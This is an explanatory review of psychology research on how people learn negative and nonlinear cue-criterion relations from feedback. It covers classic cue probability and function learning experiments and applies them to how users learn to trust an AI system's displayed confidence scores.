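# Learning negative and nonlinear cue-criterion relations, from laboratory tasks to AI confidence scores

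## How learning from uncertain cues is studied

People learn much of what they know about prediction from repeated experience. A forecaster sees the morning's readings and later the afternoon's weather, and an admissions officer sees a test score and, years later, a grade. Psychologists call the information at hand the cue and the outcome it helps to predict the criterion. Cue probability learning is learning to predict the criterion from one or more imperfect cues through trial and feedback. The main finding of this research is that how quickly people learn depends on the shape of the relation between cue and criterion. They learn quickly when the criterion rises with the cue. In *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues summarize experiments showing that people take longer to learn relations in which the criterion falls as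 the cue rises, and longer still to learn relations that change direction.

People face this kind of problem when an AI system displays a confidence score beside each answer. The score is a cue, and over many answers they can learn how far to trust it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each complete 50 rounds of such a task, with the AI's confidence as the only useful information and immediate feedback on whether the AI was right. Participants adjusted well to an AI that displayed too much or too little confidence, but had far more trouble with one that tended to be wrong when its confidence was high.

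The field began with the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied perception and held that people must infer the state of the world from several fallible signs. In 1955, Smedslund published the first study after Brunswik's own of learning from single and multiple uncertain cues. Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond in the United States, and Björkman and his student Brehmer in Sweden, then built long research programmes on the method. Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999) lists 315 publications.

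### One trial

The procedure has changed little since. In the experiments reported in *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning* (Schmitt and Dudycha, 1975), 80 psychology students saw two numbers, the cues, on a screen for about 15 seconds and had to estimate a third number in that time. The screen then showed the correct value together with the cues for about 10 seconds. Each student completed 150 of these trials. Researchers call the correct answer shown after each estimate "outcome feedback", and in most of these experiments participants have nothing else to learn from.

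Other experimenters replace the numbers with line lengths. In a display described by Busemeyer and colleagues, a bar appears at the left, the participant draws a second bar as the prediction, and a third bar then shows the correct length. The criterion can also be an event that either happens or does not. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, Castellan (1972) showed students a square or a triangle built from vertical or horizontal bars and asked which of two arrows would come next. On each of 300 trials, they had three seconds to type an answer and saw the correct arrow for two seconds. Castellan warned them beforehand that nobody could expect to be right on every trial.

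### How experimenters make a cue unreliable

That warning was accurate, because experimenters build the unreliability in. Klayman (1988), in *When Half Right is not Half Bad*, gives a typical rule:

criterion = 1/3 A + 2/3 B + C + e

A, B and C are cues, and e is a randomly generated number. Participants see the cues but not e, and because e varies between trials, two trials with identical cues can have different correct answers. The wider the spread of e, the less closely the correct answers follow the cues.

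Cue validity is the strength of the link between a cue and the criterion, usually given as a correlation. Suppose a single cue has a standard deviation of 10 and the criterion equals the cue plus random error. Without error, the validity is 1. Error with a standard deviation of 7.5 lowers it to .80, and a standard deviation of about 13.3 lowers it to .60. If the experimenter subtracts the cue instead of adding it, the validities become −.80 and −.60. Anyone who knows the direction can still predict the criterion just as well, so experimenters can compare rising and falling relations with everything else equal. Naylor and Clark did this in 1968. By Holzworth's account, they ran nine groups of ten undergraduates for 200 trials each, at validities from −.80 to +.80 in steps of .20.

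For yes-or-no events, Castellan used the equivalent correlation for two-valued variables. If both cue values and both events are equally common, a validity of .6 means that a given event occurs after one cue value 80% of the time and after the other cue value 20% of the time.

Random error also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. When a prediction misses, the learner's idea of the relation may be wrong, or the idea may be right and the error term unusually large. Klayman adds that even a learner who rightly suspects the idea cannot tell from the miss what to change. Learners will discard good ideas if they revise after every miss and keep bad ones if they attribute every miss to chance.

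With a single cue, the participant has to learn only the direction, shape and strength of its relation to the outcome. In a multiple-cue task, as Little and Lewandowsky (2012) define it in *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, each cue predicts the outcome with some probability, usually short of certainty, and the participant must also work out which cues matter and how to combine them. Failure on a multiple-cue task is therefore harder to interpret, because a participant may have learned the shape of each relation but weighted the cues badly.

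In function learning, a closely related task, the participant learns a continuous relation between cue and criterion. There is often no random error, so a wrong prediction always means the participant has more to learn. After training, the experimenter usually presents new cue values without feedback, some between the trained values and some outside their range. Sensible answers to these suggest that the participant has learned a relation rather than just memorised pairs.

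### The shapes

The table gives a small error-free example of each relation. The last column shows the linear correlation between cue and criterion over the five points.

| Relation | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 | Cue 4 | Cue 5 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive linear | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Negative linear | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | −1.00 |
| Curved but monotone | 10 | 26 | 34 | 38 | 40 | .93 |
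| Threshold | 10 | 11 | 12 | 49 | 50 | .88 |
| U | 50 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Inverted U | 10 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

In a linear relation, the criterion changes by the same amount with each step in the cue. A monotone relation, straight or curved, never changes direction, so the first four rows are all monotone. The curved relation rises by less at each step, while the threshold relation hardly changes except for a jump between cue values 3 and 4. The U and the inverted U change direction in the middle.

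In the last row, the cue determines the criterion completely, but the correlation is zero. The average cue is 3 and the average criterion is 30. The five cues differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the five criterion values differ from theirs by −20, 10, 20, 10 and −20. Multiplying the pairs gives 40, −10, 0, 10 and −40, which add up to zero because the falling half of the relation cancels the rising half. The correlation also depends on which cue values a person sees. It is .96 over the lowest three and −.96 over the highest three.

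A low correlation between cue and criterion can mean that the cue is worthless or that the relation changes direction. This problem also affects feedback. Castellan reports an experiment by Hammond in which graphs or verbal descriptions of an essentially nonlinear relation helped participants, but correlations did not. When a nonlinear relation keeps the same direction, a high correlation can hide the nonlinearity. The threshold relation has a correlation of .88, so a person who treats it as a straight line will look fairly competent but make the largest errors at the jump.

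### Scoring the predictions

Counting correct answers is a good way to score predictions when there are two possible outcomes, but not when there are many, because it treats a near miss as an error. In an example from Busemeyer and colleagues, someone predicts that an artery is 78% blocked when the true figure is 79%. The prediction is excellent but would be counted as wrong. When there are many possible outcomes, researchers therefore use one of two measures. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. Achievement is the correlation between a person's predictions and the true criterion values. According to Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, achievement is the standard measure in research that descends from Brunswik's work.

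Achievement, the correlation between predictions and true values, can disagree sharply with the size of the errors. Suppose the true values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and a person predicts 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Achievement is perfect because the predictions rise in step with the true values, yet every prediction is 20 too high. Someone who has learned nothing and answers 30 each time has a mean error of only 12. Hallgren (1974) used both measures in a master's thesis, *Effects of Cognitive Strain and Verbalization on Learning Linear and Nonlinear Relations*, and reported that results for a linear and a nonlinear rule differed overall in the size of the errors but not in the correlations. The participants chose their own cue values, which is not the usual procedure. A correlation is a good test of whether people have found the direction of a relation, but it gives little information about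 whether their predictions are at the right level, which matters a great deal with AI confidence.

Nobody can predict the random part of the criterion, so achievement has a ceiling. A person can fall short of it by having the relation wrong or by applying it inconsistently. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, call getting the relation right knowledge and applying it consistently cognitive control. Cognitive control is seldom perfect, because people often give different answers to identical cues. Suppose the best possible rule for a task would correlate .90 with the criterion. A person who knows that rule exactly, but whose answers correlate only .70 with it because they vary from trial to trial, will reach an achievement of about .63. A second person could reach the same figure by applying a mistaken rule with perfect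 consistency, but would need different help.

Schmitt and Dudycha found that, when both cues had positive validity, students whose two cues tended to rise and fall together applied their strategies more consistently than students whose cues moved in opposite directions, but their strategies matched the best strategy less closely. Achievement did not differ significantly between the groups.

People's knowledge of a cue and their consistency in using it also respond differently to noise. Dhami and Mumpower describe experiments by Brehmer in which people became less consistent as the task became less predictable. Brehmer attributed this to people changing their rule in search of better results, while noisy feedback made it hard to judge whether a change had worked. A person can therefore know more about an unreliable cue than their poor scores suggest.

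In the usual version of this analysis, knowledge means agreement between two straight-line models, one of the task and one of the person. This measure doesn't capture a person's mastery of an inverted U. Their achievement will still be high, because achievement compares predictions directly with outcomes. The equation that Hammond's group introduced has a separate term for agreement between the person and the task that the straight-line models miss. That term is close to zero in most everyday judgment tasks, but with an inverted U it can capture nearly everything the person has learned.

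### AI confidence as a cue

An AI's displayed confidence also fits the scheme, except that the criterion has only two values, because the AI's answer is either right or wrong. A single trial therefore can't show whether answers displayed with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To see the relation, someone has to collect many answers with the same displayed confidence and count how many were correct.

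A calibration curve plots those counts, with displayed confidence along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. If an AI displays 80% confidence on 100 answers and 80 are right, the point lies on the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. If only 60 are right, the point lies below the diagonal and the AI is overconfident at that level. The curve is a cue-criterion relation like those in the table and can take any of the same shapes. A score can lie on the diagonal without being useful. For example, if an AI displays 50% on every answer and is right half the time, its point is on the diagonal, but the score can't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

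To control validity with a yes-or-no criterion, Li and Steyvers drew confidence scores for right answers from one distribution and scores for wrong answers from another. The overlap between the two limited validity, as the random number does in Klayman's rule. They kept the overlap small, so that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. In their overconfident condition, the scores for right answers centred on about 88% and those for wrong answers on 50%. These settings imply that an answer displayed at 60% was right only about 1% of the time, while one displayed at 90% was almost always right. The relation between confidence and accuracy was therefore much closer to a threshold than to a straight line shifted below the diagonal.

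Participants in that experiment judged each answer "Correct" or "Wrong", so the main score could be the percentage of correct judgments. Li and Steyvers also calculated a measure closer to absolute error. For each confidence level, they compared the share of answers that participants accepted with the share that were right, then averaged the gaps. They could pool many people's trials to do this, but each participant had to infer the curve from only 50 answers spread over 11 possible confidence levels, fewer than five per level on average.

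## Relations in which a higher cue means a lower outcome

Older used cars usually sell for less, so a buyer who knows this can estimate a car's price from its age. Negative relations like this one are harder to learn from feedback than positive ones, and in the decade after 1965 psychologists tried to establish how much harder and why.

### Two early experiments

Björkman directly compared rising and falling relations in 1965, using a pencil-and-paper task with twelve-year-olds. According to Holzworth's summary, the cues and the correct answers were both lines of varying length. A longer cue line went with a longer answer for one group of children and a shorter answer for the other. The children with the rising relation learned significantly better. They also did better on cue lines that had not appeared in training, both between the trained lengths and outside their range.

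Three years later, Naylor and Clark had nine groups predict one number from another, varying the strength and direction of the relation across groups. Two correlations of equal size and opposite sign give prediction lines that are equally steep but slope in opposite directions, with the same scatter of outcomes around each line. For instance, if the criterion has a standard deviation of 10, the outcomes for any one cue value have a standard deviation of 6 whether the correlation is −.80 or +.80.

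Naylor and Clark compared the cue's correlation with the criterion to its correlation with each student's predictions. Psychologists call it matching when the two correlations agree, and Holzworth reports little or no sign of it. When the cue was positive, students' predictions followed it more closely than the criterion did, and the gap grew as the cue became weaker. Students with negative cues consistently made predictions that followed the cue less closely than the criterion did.

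The best way to predict from a single cue is to apply the right line on every trial. Those predictions correlate perfectly with the cue, however weak it is, so overshooting is not an error. When the errors in the task are random and a person uses the cue linearly, achievement is roughly the cue's correlation with the outcome multiplied by its correlation with the person's predictions. If the cue's validity is −.80 and a student's predictions correlate only −.50 with the cue, the student has the direction right but achievement is about .40, half of the .80 that was possible.

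The students' answers to a given cue value also varied more than the outcomes that followed it. The extra variation was greatest when the correlation was strong, whether positive or negative, and at very high and very low cue values. Naylor and Clark suspected that people generally tend to think of any relation as positive. Busemeyer and colleagues, who built a neural network model of function learning, note that the comparisons between rising and falling relations used straight lines, so the advantage of rising relations may or may not extend to curves.

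### Slow learning and no learning

A person who still undershoots after 200 trials may be learning slowly or may have stopped improving. Brehmer's 1973 study, in which 96 high school students learned from a single cue in three experiments, suggests slow learning. The students learned positive relations faster than negative ones. According to Holzworth, their final performance depended only on the correlation between cue and criterion, with no separate effect of the steepness of the line or the amount of random error. This suggests that students with negative cues eventually caught up with those whose positive cues were equally strong. By then, the students' predictions followed the cue more closely than the criterion did. In Naylor and Clark's experiment, this was true only of the positive groups.

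Brehmer found, oddly, that students learned faster in tasks with more random error. This may be because more error at a fixed correlation requires a steeper line, which people may notice sooner. For example, with a cue whose standard deviation is 10 and a correlation of .80, doubling the standard deviation of the error from 7.5 to 15 means doubling the slope from 1 to 2. Rolison (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*, summarises Brehmer's 1973 work differently, reporting that extra noise or a weaker cue made negative relations harder to learn but had no effect on positive ones. The two summaries may describe different comparisons, because adding noise without steepening the line also weakens the correlation. If Rolison's version is right, people are most likely to fail with weak negative cues.

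In Schmitt and Dudycha's experiments, students with negative cues did not catch up with students with positive cues. Each student had two cues, with validities of either .60 and .20 or −.60 and −.20, and there were ten students in each condition. In the more predictable of the two experiments, perfect use of both cues would have given an achievement of about .95, and only the students with positive cues improved significantly over the six blocks of 25 trials. In the less predictable experiment, where the maximum was about .84, neither group improved reliably, but achievement was again significantly higher with positive cues. Schmitt and Dudycha concluded that the students with negative cues had learned little or nothing in 150 trials. They thought the same of Naylor and Clark's students, although students who consistently undershoot may still have learned something.

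The most obvious difference between Schmitt and Dudycha's study and Brehmer's is the second cue. Students with two cues have two directions to learn, and mistakes about one cue make it harder to see how the other relates to the outcome. In half of Schmitt and Dudycha's conditions, the cues were so strongly correlated that the best rule gave them opposite signs, even when both had positive validity. In the more predictable experiment, that rule multiplied the stronger cue by about 2.03 and the weaker one by −1.61, or by −2.03 and 1.61 in the negative version. Hardly anyone would find such a rule by trial and error. The other conditions allow a cleaner comparison, because the best weights were about 1.20 and .96 in the positive version and −1.20 and −.96 in the negative version. The students with negative cues still failed in those conditions.

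Even without the best rule, a student could have reached an achievement of .60 in every negative condition by ignoring the weaker cue and predicting lower outcomes from higher values of the other. The difficulty of combining two cues can't explain why students missed that.

Weak cues do not seem to explain the failure either, because it also occurred with fairly strong ones. In two of the five experiments in Schmitt's 1973 dissertation, the validities were .80 and .60, or the same values with minus signs. Holzworth's summary again reports very low performance with negative cues and little or no evidence of learning. The dissertation is not independent confirmation, because its designs match those of the two papers that Schmitt and Dudycha published in 1975, which together also describe five experiments.

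Training length is harder to rule out. Brehmer reported a final level of performance, while Schmitt and Dudycha stopped after 150 trials. Performance showed no sign of improving across their six blocks, but a student who tries one rule after another may show no progress until finding the right one. Rolison cites experiments that Evans and colleagues published in 2003 and 2005 as evidence against any general claim that people can't learn negative relations from several cues. Participants in those experiments did less well with negative cues than with positive ones, but they still beat chance after only 80 trials, with noise making up as much as a quarter of the feedback. The safest reading of Schmitt and Dudycha's result is that people failed to learn under particular conditions, with two unnamed numerical cues, both negative, and only outcome feedback.

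Some later findings suggest that the main obstacle is discovering the falling rule. In eight experiments, Rolison found clear evidence that deliberate reasoning that people can put into words helps them learn negative cues, but not positive ones. People with greater working memory capacity, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind, tended to perform better. But giving people a second mental task after they had finished learning did not make their judgments worse. Earle reported in 1973 that people could learn a rising rule from the task alone, but needed another person to tell them the form of a falling one before they could use it.

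Falling rules can also be harder to use. In a 1971 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Brehmer had people assign numbers to lines according to different rules, and they were more skilled with a rising rule than with a falling one. But people can still use a falling rule when they know it. *Learning of Negative Cue Validities as a Function of Statistical Sophistication* (1978) reports that participants with two negative cues could use a negative rule immediately after thorough instruction. Those with more mathematical training improved faster.

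### When repeating the cue is enough

In Schmitt and Dudycha's more predictable experiment, the students with positive cues were already significantly ahead in the first 25 trials, so part of their advantage may have little to do with learning. Someone who doesn't know what to answer can repeat the cue or answer with something close to it, and this often works when a higher cue means a higher outcome.

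The size of the benefit is easy to calculate when cue and criterion have the same average and the same standard deviation, s. If their correlation is r, the average squared difference between them is

2s²(1 − r)

With a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of +.80, the average squared difference between cue and outcome is 40. A person who repeats the cue on every trial then has a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 6.3, compared with 6.0 for the best possible rule. At −.80 the average squared difference is 360, and repeating the cue gives a typical error of about 19, whereas always answering with the average would give an error of only 10. So an untrained student who repeats the cue can look like an expert from the first trial if the cue is strongly positive, but will do much worse than someone who ignores the cue if it is strongly negative.

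In most experiments on direction, the rising task has a second advantage because its correct answers look like its cues. In a 1974 experiment with 83 paid undergraduates, Slovic separated direction from this similarity, which he called compatibility, by varying both. An experimenter can make a rising relation less compatible by adding 300 to every criterion value. The correlation stays the same, but repeating the cue as the answer no longer helps. According to Holzworth, compatibility was the major determinant of learning.

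Slovic's students described methods that fit this. Malmi (1986), in *Intuitive covariation estimation*, reports that they described adding a constant to the cue, multiplying it or dividing it. Adding a constant, or multiplying or dividing by a positive number, always gives a higher answer for a higher cue, so a student can try one constant after another and never arrive at a falling rule. A falling rule requires a different kind of operation, such as subtracting the cue from 100, and a student can't learn from a run of bad results that this is the operation to try.

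The preceding point helps make sense of Eisler and Spolander's 1970 experiment, which at first looks like evidence against any difference between rising and falling relations. They trained three groups of seven sixth graders. The children saw distances marked on straight lines and had to learn which distance went with which. Two groups were given a rising relation and the third a falling one. Holzworth reports that all the groups performed about equally well and that the learning curves showed some learning in the falling group.

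Eisler and Spolander, however, had kept the sum of the squared differences between cues and correct answers constant. Suppose, for example, that the cues are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 centimetres and the correct answers fall from 5 to 1. The differences are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and their squares sum to 40. A rising relation in which every answer is about 2.8 centimetres longer than its cue has the same total. A participant who answers by repeating the cue would then have the same total squared error in both tasks, so the rising relation would no longer have an initial advantage.

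With only seven children per group, rough equality could hide a fair-sized difference. The result still agrees with Slovic's, and it raises a doubt about Björkman's experiment, in which children with the rising relation may have benefited from answering with a line like the one in front of them. Similarity probably explains a good part of the usual gap between rising and falling tasks, but it cannot explain why students still use a negative cue so badly after 150 trials with feedback.

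### Why middle values hide the direction

Slovic's other experiment that year, with 54 paid undergraduates, dealt with a different obstacle. In a falling relation, low cues go with high outcomes and high cues with low ones, but middling cues go with middling outcomes, as they do in a rising relation. For example, the outcome might equal the cue in a rising relation and 100 minus the cue in a falling one.

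| Cue | Outcome if the relation rises | Outcome if it falls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| 30 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 80 |

A student who wrongly believes that this relation is positive will be off by 80 points when the cue is 10 or 90, but exactly right when it is 50. Because the student is occasionally right, they may well mistake the large errors for noise.

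Random error makes the middle values even less useful. Suppose the outcomes vary around the true line with a standard deviation of 20. If the cue is 60, the outcome should be about 60 under a rising relation and about 40 under a falling one, so an outcome of 52 is compatible with either. If the cue is 90, the two predictions are 90 and 10, and one trial is nearly always enough to tell which relation holds. When the error is normally distributed, the average strength of the evidence grows with the square of the gap between the predictions. The gap at a cue of 90 is four times the gap at 60, so one trial at 90 provides about as much evidence on average as 16 trials at 60.

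Cue values near the average are also common in these experiments. In Schmitt and Dudycha's tasks, the cues and the criterion all had an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If the cue values were normally distributed, about 38% of them fell within 5 points of the average. In that range, the correct line for the stronger cue, which had a validity of −.60, is at most 6 points from its rising mirror image. For a student using only that cue, outcomes scatter around the correct line with a standard deviation of 8. The feedback on those trials therefore probably gave students little evidence of whether the relation was positive or negative.

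Slovic removed the intermediate values, which according to Holzworth made the negative relation much easier to learn. Slovic attributed the result to people's ability to test hypotheses about relations. That explanation works only if students start out expecting a rising relation, as they do in Brehmer's theory that people try a rising straight line first. Intermediate values are equally uninformative about a rising relation, but they do no harm to a student whose first guess is right. A student who started out expecting a falling relation should have the same trouble learning a rising one.

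Another possible explanation is that, without middle values, the task is close to a two-part rule, that low cues go with high outcomes and high cues with low outcomes, which people may find easier to remember as well as to test. Under either explanation, the choice of cue values affects how fast people learn a negative relation. This would also apply to an AI that tends to be wrong when its confidence is high, since people would see little sign of the reversal in its middling scores.

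### Numbers, lines and words

Malmi doubted that the earlier experiments had measured people's natural sense of how things vary together. He suspected that the prediction task leads students to do arithmetic, which interferes with that sense. In his first experiment, 142 students watched 100 pairs of three-digit numbers, each pair shown for about a second. He told them to imagine that they were guidance counsellors looking at pairs of aptitude scores. They made no predictions and received no feedback while watching. Afterwards they saw ten new numbers and estimated the partner of each.

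Malmi used the slope of those estimates to calculate the correlation each group seemed to believe in. Later experiments replaced the numbers with pairs of lines, or with a word and a line whose length depended on how pleasant or how familiar people find the word. The table gives the correlation in the material and, after the arrow, the correlation implied by the students' estimates. The figures for pairs of lines come from a second viewing.

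| Material | Positive | Near zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of numbers | .63 → .69 | −.01 → .51 | −.61 → .19 |
| Pairs of lines | .59 → .58 | .01 → .15 | −.59 → −.46 |
| Pleasantness of a word and a line | .60 → .73 | .00 → .29 | −.60 → −.58 |
| Familiarity of a word and a line | .60 → .74 | .00 → .30 | −.60 → −.56 |

With numbers, students shown a clearly negative relation gave estimates that rose slightly. Even when the correlation was a perfect −1.00, their estimates implied an average correlation of only −.08. About as many students in this condition gave rising estimates as falling ones, and only four gave estimates that fell steeply. Two others noticed that the numbers in every pair added up to the same total, and Malmi replaced these students because he wanted impressions, not calculation. In a repetition of the experiment, he showed students the same pairs again. At a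 correlation of −.61, the number who gave falling estimates rose from four of the 20 to eight.

With the other materials, the students got the direction right, even when they saw two relations at once. When Malmi showed pairs in which pleasantness went with longer lines and familiarity with shorter ones, the implied correlation for the negative relation was −.42, somewhat weaker than when students saw that relation alone. These results are good evidence that people can detect a negative relation.

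Malmi attributed the difficulty to a bias specific to numbers. His experiments leave some doubt about what that bias is, because he had sped up the number pairs to prevent arithmetic and students still missed the negative relation. One possible explanation is copying, since a person who sees 456 and has to name another number can easily name one near it, but can't copy a word's pleasantness into the length of a line. Line lengths can also be copied, however, and the results for line pairs don't fully fit Malmi's conclusion that the two directions differed only in sign. After one viewing, students shown a correlation of .59 had an implied correlation of .42, while those shown −.59 had one of only −.21. The gap narrowed on the second viewing. Björkman's children also worked with lines and did better when the relation was positive, so changing the material reduces the difficulty but doesn't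 reliably remove it.

Meaningful names can also close the gap between positive and negative cues, though not in every experiment. In 1975 Muchinsky and Dudycha had 160 undergraduates predict a criterion from two cues. Some students saw the cues labelled "Cue 1" and "Cue 2", while others predicted a loan applicant's credit score from average monthly debt and average number of creditors. Holzworth reports that positive cues gave significantly better predictions when the labels were abstract, but positive and negative cues gave comparable achievement when the labels described a loan. More debt plausibly means a lower score, so students could infer the direction from the names. Busemeyer and colleagues describe the same effect in single-cue tasks, where people perform best when the label suggests the true relation and worst when it suggests the opposite, though they gradually adjust even then.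 But in Muchinsky's 1973 dissertation, which used the same loan problem, students did better with positive cues even though common sense favours a negative relation.

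## Relations that rise and then fall

More water helps a houseplant up to a point and harms it after that. People can't learn such a relation just by finding its direction, because the outcome rises with the cue in one part of the range and falls in another. Experimenters usually create U and inverted-U relations with a quadratic function, in which the criterion depends on the square of the cue's distance from a turning point.

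### A nonlinear cue beside a linear one

In 1965 Hammond and Summers tested whether people could learn to use a nonlinear cue. They gave 30 people two cues, one related linearly to the criterion and the other nonlinearly. Each cue alone allowed some prediction, and using both correctly allowed perfect prediction. Holzworth reports that people could improve both their overall accuracy and their use of the nonlinear cue, and that performance varied with the instructions about the task.

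Summers and Hammond followed this in 1966 with an experiment on 90 people. They varied how much of the criterion depended on each cue and gave people one of three levels of information about the task. Both affected how accurate people were and how heavily they relied on each cue.

In a task like this, a person can do quite well without noticing the nonlinear cue. If the two cues are unrelated and the linear one accounts for half of the variation in the criterion, someone who uses the linear cue perfectly and ignores the other will reach an achievement of about .71. If the linear cue accounts for 80% of the variation, achievement will be about .89. The effect of the nonlinear cue looks like random error to this person, and people who expect some error have little reason to search for a second rule. The improvement that Hammond and Summers found is therefore fairly good evidence that people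 can learn to use a nonlinear cue, but weaker evidence that they can do so from outcome feedback alone, since instructions made a difference.

### What a straight line predicts

The table compares two straight lines with the inverted U from the earlier table of shapes. One is the rising line that learners start with, according to Brehmer's 1974 theory. The other is the flat line, which has the smallest squared error of any straight line for these five points. Each error is the prediction minus the correct answer.

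| Cue | Correct answer | Rising line | Error | Flat line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 30 | +20 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | −20 | 30 | −10 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | −20 | 30 | −20 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 30 | −10 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | +40 | 30 | +20 |

The rising line is exactly right at cue values 1 and 4, too low at 2 and 3, and 40 too high at 5. The obvious fix is to lower the predictions for high cues. If the learner does this by tilting the line around its middle, the error at 5 shrinks, but the prediction at 1 becomes too high. Once the line is flat, the predictions are too high at both ends and too low everywhere between. If the learner keeps tilting until the line falls from 50 to 10, the predictions at 2 and 5 become exactly right, but the prediction at 1 is now 40 too high.

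Tilting the line this way does not change the average size of the errors, which is 16 for the rising line, the flat line, the falling line and every line in between. The average squared error falls from 480 for the rising line to 280 for the flat one, because squaring gives extra weight to the large miss at the end. So a learner has a reason to give up the rising line only if large misses matter disproportionately to them. Moving the flat line up to 40 would reduce the average size of the errors to 14, the lowest possible for a straight line.

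Someone who assumes a rising line makes the largest error at the top of the cue's range. If an AI's accuracy rose and then fell as its displayed confidence increased, a user who assumed a rising line would overtrust the AI most at the highest confidence.

### A curve compared with no pattern

A learner could also memorise which answer goes with which cue instead of looking for a rule. Carroll's 1963 experiment helps separate memorising from learning the curve. The cue was the position of a V-shaped mark along a narrow rectangle, and people answered by placing a vertical mark on a line below it. Carroll taught 15 of the 26 positions and kept the other 11 to test whether people could fill in and extend the relation. Three conditions used a simple continuous relation, two linear and one quadratic, while three others paired cues and answers at random.

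Busemeyer and colleagues report the average absolute errors over training for a linear and a quadratic relation, and for a version of each that kept the same cues and answers but shuffled the answers. They also trained their neural network on the same pairs.

| Learner and relation | Continuous relation | Same values paired at random |
|---|---|---|
| People, linear | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| People, quadratic | 0.58 | 1.29 |
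| Network, linear | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Network, quadratic | 0.13 | 0.29 |

People's error on the quadratic relation was 0.58, about 55% lower than on its shuffled version. The linear relation cut the error by about 97% compared with its own shuffled version. People in the shuffled condition had the same marks to place and the same number of pairs to remember, so the quadratic relation helped people a good deal, though much less than the linear one did. Without the shuffled versions, an error of 0.58 could have meant that people had found no pattern and were struggling to remember 15 separate pairs, or that they had trouble placing the marks accurately.

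The shuffled versions also show that the shape of the relation explains only part of the raw difference between 0.03 and 0.58. Neither shuffled version had a pattern to learn, yet the error was more than a third higher for the quadratic set. The answers in that set were evidently harder to get right to begin with, so each relation needs to be compared with its own shuffled version.

People seem to learn random pairs differently from pairs linked by a function. In the doctoral dissertation *Effect of mnemonic variables on function and category learning*, participants given random pairs relied on memory for individual pairs and showed the usual effects of list length and position in the list. Those effects disappeared when a function linked the cues and answers, which suggests that participants had learned a rule. Carroll's participants, however, gave answers that varied smoothly with the cue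 even when the correct answers did not, so some of their error may have come from looking for a continuous relation where there was none.

Carroll argued that learning by association could not explain why continuous relations are easier to learn than random ones. If people merely store which answer goes with which cue, it should not matter whether neighbouring cues have similar answers. The network learns only associations, yet it learns continuous relations more easily, because what it learns about one cue value spreads to similar values. This spread helps learning when neighbouring cues have similar answers and hinders it when they don't. When Busemeyer and colleagues made the spread very narrow, the advantage of continuous relations disappeared, as Carroll had said it would.

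The network made larger errors on the quadratic relation than on the linear one, even though it had no initial preference for a rising line in these runs. The likely reason is that blending the answers for nearby cues flattens a curve. If a learner blends the answers 40, 50 and 40 at the top of an inverted U, it predicts about 43 for the middle cue instead of 50. Blending 20, 30 and 40 on a straight line gives 30, which is correct. Expecting relations to rise may make a U harder for people, but they would probably have some trouble with it anyway. The sizes of the network's errors and the human errors are not comparable, because the calculation first averaged the network's predictions, which removed some of the variation.

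If bends make a relation harder to learn, more bends should make it harder still. Byun compared a rising line, a quadratic relation and a cyclic one, a wave that goes up and down at least twice within the range of cues. Busemeyer and colleagues report that errors were largest for the cyclic relation and smallest for the line. They knew of no other comparison between a cyclic and a quadratic relation, but thought the difference large enough to trust. They also think people can learn cyclic relations. Comparing the wave with a shuffled version of it would have shown how much of its pattern Byun's participants had found.

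A change of direction seems to be harder to learn than a downward slope. Busemeyer and colleagues cite a 1995 study by DeLosh in which people learned a falling straight line more quickly than a quadratic relation. Someone who has trouble with a falling line has to replace one direction with another, but learning an inverted U means keeping both directions and learning where to switch between them.

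### The slope comes before the bend

In 1972, De Klerk and Oppe studied the order in which people learn the parts of a curved relation. Sixteen people learned from a single cue, with a linear or a quadratic relation and with two amounts of random variation in the feedback. Holzworth reports that the linear relation was easier and that more variation made the task harder. With the quadratic relation, people tried to improve the linear part of their predictions before the curved part.

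Researchers can measure these parts separately. With five evenly spaced cues, they can find the slope by multiplying the five predictions by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, adding the results and dividing by 10. To find the bend, they multiply the same predictions by 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2, add the results and divide by 14. The inverted U in the table above has a slope of 0 and a bend of −10, while the rising line has a slope of 10 and a bend of 0. Suppose a learner who began with the rising line is partway through learning the inverted U and answers 16, 33, 40, 37 and 24. The slope has fallen from 10 to 2, and the bend is −5, half that of the inverted U.

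When the relation is a symmetrical U or inverted U, the best-fitting straight line is flat. A learner who starts with a rising line has to flatten it first. In the example, this removes only 200 of the 480 points of squared error, and the other 280 remain until the learner adds a bend. A person who stopped training at the flat stage would seem to have learned nothing, because flat predictions don't correlate with anything.

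De Klerk and Oppe's explanation, the progression hypothesis, is that people begin with the simpler components of a relation and move to more complex ones with practice. Sixteen people is a small sample, but two experiments from 1974 support the same idea. Sheets and Miller gave 80 male undergraduates multiple-cue tasks with rising, falling, U-shaped or inverted-U relations. The students learned the linear relations better because they detected linear patterns more accurately than nonlinear ones. Those given U-shaped and inverted-U relations also differed in how well they detected the linear part of the task. Sheets and Miller took this as a sign that students started out expecting a rising line and looked for linear patterns before nonlinear ones.

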